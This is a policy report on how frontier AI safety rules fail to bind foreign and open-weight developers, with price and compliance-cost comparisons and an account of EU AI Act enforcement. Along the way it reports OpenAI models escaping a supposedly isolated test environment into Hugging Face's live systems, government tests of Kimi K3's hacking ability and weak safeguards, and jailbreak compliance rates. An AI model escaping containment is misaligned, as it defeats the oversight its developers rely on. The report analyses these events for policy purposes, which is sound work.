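# Foreign and open-weight AI developers outside the reach of frontier AI safety rules

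## Safety rules that bind some developers and not others

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that can write software can also help someone break into it, and governments have begun to impose safety duties on the companies that build such models. A frontier AI mandate is a binding rule that requires developers to test, document, report on or safeguard their most capable models. Four duties recur in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares US state bills with rules abroad. A developer must write and update a safety framework, which sets out the severe harms its models might cause and its measures against them. It must also publish that framework, often with parts redacted, check its models for dangerous capabilities, and act to prevent catastrophic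 outcomes.

Following safety rules takes money and time, and some developers don't have to comply. They may work in a country the law does not reach, give their models away as downloads, or be too small for the law to cover. How much this matters depends partly on economics.

### The free-rider problem

Suppose two labs, A and B, sell models of about equal ability. Each spends $90 on computing and staff for every unit of service it sells (the numbers here are invented). Lab A spends another $10 per unit on tests for dangerous capabilities, filters that block requests for help with weapons, and people who watch for misuse. Lab B does none of this. Lab A must charge $100 to break even, while Lab B can charge $95 and make a profit.

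Most buyers will pick B, which is a sensible choice for them. If a criminal uses B's model to attack a hospital, the hospital bears the loss, not the buyer who wanted cheaper code. B is also what economists call a free rider. It gains from A's spending because A's safety research is free to read and every disaster A prevents spares the whole industry some public anger. A can either keep paying for safety and lose customers or stop paying.

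Safeguards can also drive away legitimate customers. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models, tried to analyse a break-in to its own systems in July 2026. The analysis required giving real attack commands to a model. The safeguards on the leading US models blocked this because their developers could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines instead.

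The problem is most acute when safety would require a developer to stop. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, once promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The promise was in the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what all frontier developers do. If one developer paused while others went ahead, Anthropic wrote in the new version, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet, so the best-known case of a lab loosening a safety promise because of competitors is based on a forecast about them.

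Some pressure runs the other way, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice swayed them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. This is one executive's account of hiring, and Amodei also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Still, it suggests that lab B's savings have a downside, if only that some people would rather work for A.

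### The case for one rule, and what it assumes

A law that makes both labs spend the $10 removes B's advantage. The labs compete on quality again, and even buyers who never considered safety get it. Removing this kind of advantage was an explicit aim of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. A California State Senate press release said the bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Anthropic endorsed the bill in similar terms, warning that without it labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes "in order to compete".

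SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, which is fairly cheap. Later proposals would require more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough. By November Amodei was proposing a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. An embedded evaluator costs more than a published document, and a speed limit could make a company lose its lead. As the rules get stricter, it therefore matters more which developers they don't cover.

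Suppose there is also a lab C, which is as good as the other two, spends $90, charges $95 and can't be made to test its models by any regulator. A was losing customers to B before the law, and now both lose customers to C. The mandate may still have done some good, since B now tests its models, but if enough buyers move to C, the amount of untested AI in use could go up. This movement of use or development towards developers outside the rules is called leakage, a term borrowed from climate policy, where a carbon tax in one country can push factories into another. The case for a uniform mandate assumes that there is no lab C, or that C is too weak to matter.

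Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that leakage is likely because restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative sends demand to providers outside Western rules. The evidence is indirect. Gomes cites AI chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show people getting around restrictions, but not customers leaving a developer because safety rules had raised its prices.

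Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coverage is the hard part of the plan. The plan has three steps: a commitment to embedded evaluators that a company can make alone, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Chinese developers are included only in the third step, which Amodei qualifies with "to the extent this is possible".

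The companies that want the same rules for all developers also have the most to lose to cheaper rivals. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big US labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. Uren relays a claim from an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading labs or their allies lobby every few months for a ban on open-weight models. A lab bound by safety rules has reason to call an unbound rival reckless, whether or not it is. The merits of the free-rider argument don't depend on who makes it, but estimates of how large the rival's advantage is deserve more suspicion when they come from the bound lab.

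### Weights, and degrees of openness

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data to change how it behaves.

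The developer of a closed model keeps the model file private. Customers use an app or an API (a connection that lets one program call another) to send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner. Claude and GPT work this way. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer does not control the copies, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that developers cannot take copies back.

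Open source is a stricter term than open weight, although people often use them interchangeably. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves it for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can replicate and study them. Few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for in its standard definition. Nvidia comes closer than most with its Nemotron models because it publishes a good part of their training data.

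Licences vary too. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once revenue passes $20 million. Lambert does not count licences with such conditions as open source. A law that goes easier on "open-source" models therefore has to define which licences qualify.

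### Three ways to be outside a rule

An outside developer is one that a given mandate does not bind in practice. A developer can be outside one mandate but not another. The French company Mistral, which publishes weights, is plainly within reach of EU law, but a Californian regulator would find it harder to enforce rules against it. A developer can be outside a mandate because of its location, how it releases its models, or its size.

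Whether a safety rule binds a developer depends partly on where the developer is located. Regulators can fine a company that has offices, staff or money within their borders. A law may also cover foreign companies that sell into the market, as the EU's does, but the regulator then has to find a way to make them comply.

How a model is released also affects which safety rules its developer must, or can, follow. Some laws exempt open models from part of their requirements. Certain duties also become impossible to carry out once the weights are public. For example, a developer cannot monitor for misuse on computers it has no connection to.

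Lawmakers deliberately exempt smaller models and developers from some safety rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that its strictest safety duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual legal measure of a model's size), and Gomes notes that the small open models people can run on their own machines may fall below that threshold. SB 53 was to apply only to labs with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AI News' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*. Anthropic praised the exemption for startups as a way to spare companies unlikely to build dangerous models.

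Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows that a developer's location and its form of release limit regulators in different ways. Moonshot unveiled the model on 17 July and at first sold it only as a hosted service. At that stage, only Moonshot's location put it beyond American or European rules, and a government that wanted the model out of its market could have tried to block the service or the payments. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would help by letting other organisations host the model on their own machines. Moonshot published them on 27 July. An American company could then run Kimi K3 in an American data centre without dealing with Moonshot, so blocking Moonshot's servers would have achieved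 much less.

Amazon is the reverse case. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, an open-weight model for software work. US law can clearly reach Amazon, so if a duty doesn't apply to Ergo, the reason is how Amazon released it or where the law sets its thresholds. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, or download it from Hugging Face. Amazon can cut off a customer on Bedrock but can do nothing about a downloaded copy. A small San Francisco startup with a closed model, meanwhile, could be outside SB 53 simply because its revenue is too low.

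The two kinds of gap need different remedies. California can lower a threshold or narrow an exemption by passing another bill. It cannot extend its jurisdiction to a Beijing company that way, so reaching one takes sanctions, conditions on market access or rules made in China. A single gap may be enough to undermine the rules. Özcan and colleagues observe that when one company judges a model too dangerous to release openly, another can publish a comparable one with minimal evaluation.

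### The main outside developers in late 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese labs the global default for open-weight AI. Four of these labs matter most here.

- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. It published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model as of early December, on 4 November.
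- DeepSeek releases its models under the permissive MIT licence. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names its V4.1-Flash among the most capable open-weight models.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family. It previewed Qwen3.8 in July and promised to publish the weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).
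- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Its GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found for the research group Epoch AI.

The group of American open-weight developers is growing. Nvidia publishes Nemotron, and Meta has released Muse Spark Open under a licence with its own conditions. The startup Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build large open-weight models. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo ranks first among US open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it published. These companies are less firmly outside the rules than the Chinese labs, because US regulators can reach all of them if the law is written to cover them.

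They are all serious enough competitors to cast doubt on the assumption behind uniform mandates. Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed model on general ability, and Ergo about six. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models, seven of them Chinese-built, among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

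### Three tests

Whether these developers defeat the purpose of a mandate depends first on whether there is a safety-cost gap. Outside models are often cheaper. Xinhua reported that Kimi K3 was a third of the price of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model. But a low price can also come from efficient engineering, thin margins or training on a rival's outputs. If lab C would still undercut lab A after paying for the same tests, repealing the mandate would not remove A's disadvantage.

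Whether law can close the gap, if there is one, depends on which of the three routes out of the rules a developer has taken and on whether anyone can enforce a duty after the model's weights have spread.

If the rules continue to bind only some developers, those developers might lose so much business that they cut their own safety work or lobby to weaken the rules. They might also keep most of their customers because their models are better, in which case the rules would still cover most of the AI that people use.

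## How much of the price gap comes from avoided safety costs

AI companies bill software developers by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word, and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Anthropic and OpenAI charge $40 for a million written tokens from their newest top models, and Moonshot charges $10 for the same number from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Safety rules probably account for less than a dollar of that $30 gap, although they may cost the American companies more than that in lost customers.

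| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (closed) | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (closed) | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (closed) | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI (closed) | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (open-weight) | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (open-weight) | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (open-weight) | $0.44 | $1.32 |

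These are list prices in US dollars per million tokens. The Fable and GPT prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives Moonshot's price and notes that it is half that of Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's rates, from its *Models & Pricing*, took effect in August and apply for seven hours each weekday. DeepSeek charges half as much the rest of the time.

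OpenAI's prices are the best clue to where the gap comes from, because they show that a regulated developer can match or beat Chinese prices. GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI makes under the same laws. OpenAI also sells a small model, GPT-6 Luna, for $0.25 per million output tokens on its discounted Flex tier, compared with DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.66 for V4 Flash.

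It is easier to match a price with a weaker model, so the comparison has to include ability. Willison reports scores on an index of ten tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its October launch, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, five times Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored slightly higher.

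Buyers who pay more for closed models get better performance on harder work. PyTorchKR's *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean developer forum's digest of Moonshot's launch post, highlights two tests where Kimi falls far behind. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very difficult academic questions, Kimi scored 39.4 against 65.8 for GPT-6 Astra. On ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild whole programs, it scored 31.5 against 65.0 for a closed rival.

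A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a cheap answer, because some models use more tokens per answer. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens to complete the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. At $10 per million tokens, that output would cost $1,500. A model that wrote the median number of tokens could charge about $17 per million and cost the buyer the same. If Opus 5.5 is close to the median, most of its apparent price disadvantage disappears.

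The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, found in its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

### Computing, research and profit

The cost of running the model is the easiest to estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of serving Moonshot's previous generation of models at $0.32 to $0.39 per million tokens on Nvidia H200 chips. The figure covers input and output tokens combined, at a ratio of eight to one, and assumes the models are run by a large cloud company that owns its chips. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are about 2.8 times as big. If cost rises in proportion to size, which is a crude assumption, running them costs around $1 per million tokens.

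At the same eight-to-one mix, the list price is $2.89 per million tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $11.56 for Claude Fable 5.2. Actual revenue is lower because both companies heavily discount input that a customer sends repeatedly. Moonshot therefore seems to have up to $2 per million tokens left after computing costs to cover research, staff, idle machines and profit. The same calculation isn't possible for Fable because Anthropic does not disclose the model's size. Fable could be several times more expensive to run, in which case computing costs explain a good part of the price gap.

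Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026), so it is not keeping much of what remains after computing costs as profit. It spends the money on computing capacity and the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year. A developer a few months behind can skip some of that expense by learning from published methods and avoiding approaches that have already failed. Part of the price of Fable therefore pays for experiments that Moonshot did not have to run.

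In November both American companies cut the output price of their top model from $50 to $40. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its safeguards against cyberattacks at the same time. If safeguards made up a large part of the price, tightening them should have made a 20% cut difficult. Cheaper computing or stronger competition evidently outweighed the cost of the safeguards.

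Governments or investors may also be covering part of the Chinese labs' costs. The prices other companies charge to host the same open-weight models offer a partial check, because those companies have to cover their own costs. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a better test case than Kimi because its licence lets anyone host it without paying DeepSeek, whereas large hosts of Kimi need an agreement with Moonshot.

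In early August, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro (karozieminski, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*). Several outside hosts charged $3.20 to $3.83 for the same model, although a few resellers charged $1.78 to $2.70, according to the comparison site modelcompare.dev (*DeepSeek V4 Pro*). DeepSeek was either far more efficient than these hosts or selling below cost. DeepSeek (2026) then announced that its output price would rise on 16 August to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 off-peak.

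Doubleword, an outside host, now matches those rates exactly. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists a price of $3.96 for immediate answers and $1.98 for batches that can wait. Its *Kimi K3* lists that model at $3 and $15, the same prices Moonshot charges. A host could be losing money to win customers, but more likely any discount on running V4 Pro largely ended in August. State help with training, such as cheap loans or free computing time, would not appear in this comparison because outside hosts do not pay for training.

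### How much distillation explains

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can save a developer a lot of expensive trial and error. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, claims that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this claim to K3's uneven abilities. The model came close to the leaders in many areas but did badly at writing cyberattacks. Distillation could produce that pattern because Anthropic's safeguards divert many hacking questions to weaker models, so anyone copying Fable's answers would collect few good examples of attacks.

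Moonshot's next model makes the explanation less convincing. K3.1 Pro starts from the same base model as K3 but had much more of the later training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. K3 scored 33.3 on Moonshot's internal test of writing attack code, while an early version of K3.1 Pro scored 90.5, as PyTorchKR relays. K3's weakness could therefore have been a gap in its own training that Moonshot filled within three months. Moonshot may still have copied Claude, and K3.1 Pro may have drawn on other models too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the gains to training across hundreds of subject areas and to better engineering, but Moonshot, as the accused company, has an interest in crediting its own work.

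Neither side has put a dollar figure on the saving from distillation. Its effect on price is limited because it reduces research costs, but the finished model needs the same chips to run as any other model of its size. Distillation may affect a model's ability more than its price. A lab that could not copy other models this way might have to charge $10 for a noticeably worse model.

A safety mandate would not equalise any of these costs. A law can make Moonshot test its models, but testing would not make its engineers less efficient or its investors less patient. Stopping distillation would take a different kind of rule, and Anthropic would need help to enforce it in Beijing.

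### What the rules cost a developer

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, do not specify what compliance costs. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does not either. The best-known official estimate comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its value. That estimate is of limited use here because it was meant for products such as recruitment software, and the Act did not yet contain duties for general-purpose models.

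Paperwork is probably the smallest safety cost for a frontier developer. A few lawyers and researchers can write a safety framework and keep it up to date. Anthropic and several other large labs had frameworks before any law required them, so the law adds to their costs only by making them keep practices they would otherwise have dropped.

The computing time for tests is also cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65. Government testers later gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a similar simulated attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. Even if K3 had used every token and Moonshot had billed them all at its output rate of $15 per million, the total would have been $15,000, or $40,000 at Fable's rate.

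Staff cost much more than computing time. They have to build the simulated network, check whether the model succeeded and decide what the result means for a release. An external audit adds a second team, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would add a permanent third team.

Suppose all of this costs $50 million a year, which is an assumption and not an estimate from any developer. That would pay for 100 people at $500,000 each, including equipment and computing time. Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so $50 million would be 0.07% of revenue, or about three cents of Fable's $40 price. If the cost were twenty times higher, at $1 billion a year, it would account for 59 cents of the price. For safety work to explain the whole $30 gap, Anthropic would have to spend about $51 billion a year on it.

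The same $50 million safety cost is 25% of revenue for a company that takes in $200 million. A lab charging $10 would have to raise its price to $12.50 to cover it, assuming it kept all its customers. That is still far below $40, but a company with thin margins might not survive the change. SB 53 partly accounts for this by exempting frontier developers with revenue under $500 million from heavier duties such as publishing a safety framework, though they must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. At that threshold, $50 million is 10% of revenue. A uniform mandate can therefore burden a small challenger much more than the market leader, which is one reason to be wary when a market leader asks for one.

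The example assumes that a small lab needs the same safety team as a large one. A small lab would have fewer models to test and fewer users to monitor, so 25% is probably too high. But a lab without a safety team has to hire one, while Anthropic can use the staff it already has.

Some kinds of compliance have a published price. OpenAI charges 10% extra to process data in a particular region or to meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Anthropic adds 10% for processing only in the United States. These surcharges are for data and security requirements and may include some profit, so they are only a rough guide to what AI safety rules would cost. But they show that a requirement can raise the price of every request when it affects how a company runs each one, rather than what it does once before release. GPT-6.2 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro cost the same, so an extra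 10% on one of them could decide a sale.

### Safeguards and lost customers

Safeguards also add a computing cost to every request, because a system has to check what users ask. The limits on what customers can do may be a larger burden. Anthropic sends many biology and cybersecurity questions, including some asked for legitimate reasons, to older Claude models. It has already had to revise the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 because they blocked too much harmless work. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, which will put off some companies with confidential material.

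Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give vetted customers fuller access, and these earn revenue as well as costing money to run. OpenAI charges approved security teams $100 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Cyber, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra. Its equivalent for life scientists, GPT-6 Rosalind, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra. The higher price for GPT-6 Cyber might cover the vetting, or OpenAI might have found that security teams will pay more for a model that helps them. A customer who fails the checks or doesn't want to wait can download a Chinese model instead, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

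Skipping safeguards gives an outside developer advantages that don't appear in its listed prices. It saves little on each token, but it can serve customers whom a regulated developer turns away. A mandate that covered both developers would remove this advantage for models the outside developer hosts itself, but it would do much less about downloaded copies, because users can remove the safeguards. A regulated developer can also lose sales when a release is delayed, whatever price it charges.

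### What outside developers leave out

Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, jointly tested the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the outside developer Moonshot. They published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the safeguards did not stop K3 from trying to write attack code or carry out attacks during the tests.

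Most of the assessment concerns how good K3 was at this. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for the stages it reaches. K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target machine. The best models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

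The institutes' other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. However, the simulation had no defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against K3.

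The institutes called this work preliminary and ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's overall cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it depends on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison shows that K3 was less capable, but not how much more willing it was to help than the public versions of Claude or GPT.

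In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, the company's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those models are now more than a year old. A later CAISI evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, covered hacking, programming, science, mathematics and how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. Those results are useful to a government choosing which models to trust, but they give little indication of how much safety work Moonshot had done.

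Ratings of whole companies show a less clear division between the two countries. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on their safety practices. In the Winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all received grades in the D range, but so did the American companies Meta and xAI.

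Moonshot has also done some safety work that no American law required. Before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cybersecurity from part of the training data and from the practice tasks. PyTorchKR reports that this lowered the model's score on Moonshot's internal attack test from 90.5 to 81.0, and that Moonshot published both the method and the result. Removing data suits an open-weight model because every copy then lacks the removed knowledge. Even after this small reduction, K3.1 Pro scored well over twice as high as K3 on the same test, so Moonshot still released a much more dangerous model than its previous one. Outsiders cannot repeat the test to check the scores.

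According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warned users in K3's release notes that the model might make unexpected decisions on their behalf when instructions were ambiguous, and advised them to set explicit limits. A frontier AI mandate might require this sort of warning, although the warning leaves the precautions to the user.

American labs have failed even at precautions they pay for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment the company believed was isolated and had reached Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test rather than the models, and they argue that regulators give too little attention to how companies run a model compared with the terms on which they release it.

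## How EU law reaches developers outside the EU

The EU's AI Act legally binds Moonshot and DeepSeek just as it binds OpenAI. A developer can fall under it without having an office, staff or servers in Europe. But the European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on AI models through its AI Office, has few ways to make a company in Beijing comply, and there is no public sign yet that it has tried.

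### Who has to comply

The Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 2, these duties apply wherever the provider is located. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it, free or for a fee, for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity.

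The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the EU market. These include offering it through an API or a cloud service, building it into a chatbot, uploading it to a public repository and copying it onto a customer's own machines. A company can also place a model on the market without giving anyone else access, if it uses the model internally in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

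A lab can therefore train a model in Beijing without any obligations under EU law, provided it never offers the model in Europe. A lab's obligations are less clear while it is still developing a model it plans to sell there. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural loophole, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing.

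The guidelines narrow the loophole a little. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its first large training run. A provider that expects a model to pass the threshold for systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not finished. A Chinese lab planning a European launch should therefore notify the Commission months beforehand, but if it doesn't, the Commission may not learn of the model until the launch is announced.

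### What a provider owes

Article 53 applies to every provider, with some exemptions for open-source models. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give usable information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 adds expensive duties only for providers of systemic-risk models. These providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

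If Kimi K3 is a systemic-risk model, Moonshot had to assess and mitigate the risks from its hacking ability before offering it in the EU. The British and American institutes measured that ability in July. Safeguards that did not stop the model from trying to write attack code would be hard to defend as adequate.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from this requirement too.

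A lab can meet this requirement by hiring a firm in the EU to represent it, without opening an office there. This gives the Commission a European address and someone obliged to answer its letters, but the Commission can't collect fines from the representative, because Article 101 provides for fines only on providers. A lab that never appoints a representative commits a further breach of the Act, but the penalty is another fine on the same company outside the EU.

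Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission does not expect them to retrain the model where that would be impossible or disproportionate. This grace period covers DeepSeek's R1, which made the company famous in January 2025, but not Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

Some models released after the cutoff may also have until 2027 to comply, because the guidelines count a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. DeepSeek released V3.1 in late August 2025 but built it on a base from December 2024, so it could argue that V3.1 qualifies for the later deadline. This will matter less as people stop using the older models.

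### What the Commission can do about a breach

The Commission can start by asking for documents under Article 91. Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), published in July, sets out detailed rules on these powers. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines it runs on. It can ask for the same access that the provider's own employees have, and for more if the tests require it. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm and an apparent breach, it can order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

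Much of this is unnecessary for an open-weight model, because the Commission can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it without asking Moonshot. The Commission would still need Moonshot to provide its incident reports, its training records and evidence of how well it guards its unreleased models.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Anthropic, at its current revenue, could face a fine of about $2 billion. A lab with a turnover of €200 million could face a fine of €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover.

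The maximum fine may not be enough to persuade a small lab to comply. If a full safety programme cost $50 million a year, the fine would be roughly a third of what the lab saved in one year by not running it. A small lab could probably run a cheaper programme, and the Commission could fine it more than once. Still, losing European customers looks like a more serious threat to a small lab than the fine.

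A fine also takes time, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each formal step it takes in the investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court.

### Three routes into Europe

A Chinese lab that sells Europeans access to a chatbot or an API is clearly the provider. It still controls the model, so it can obey an order by adding a filter, blocking certain requests or ending service in Europe.

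If the lab refuses, the Commission may be able to get access to its website restricted. The AI Office enforces the Act for apps as well as models when the same company makes both. The Act, as originally adopted, gave it the powers of a market surveillance authority in such cases, meaning a regulator that takes dangerous products off sale. Such an authority can have internet companies restrict access to a website if there is a serious risk and nothing else works. Some users would get around a block, but most businesses would not want to run their software on a service they had to reach that way.

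When the lab uploads its weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the European Commission's guidelines treat the lab as the provider, not the company that hosts the repository. Moonshot therefore owes the EU the same evaluations for a free download as for a paid subscription. The Commission can order Moonshot to withdraw the model, but Moonshot could do little more than delete its own page.

An order would achieve the most between the launch of a paid service and the release of the weights. For Kimi K3 that interval was ten days in July, and it ended less than a week before the Commission's powers took effect. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on 4 November. By then the Commission could have issued an emergency order, but it would have needed evidence of a breach and of an urgent risk. A few weeks is very little time to gather that evidence, especially if the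 Commission first had to find out whom to contact.

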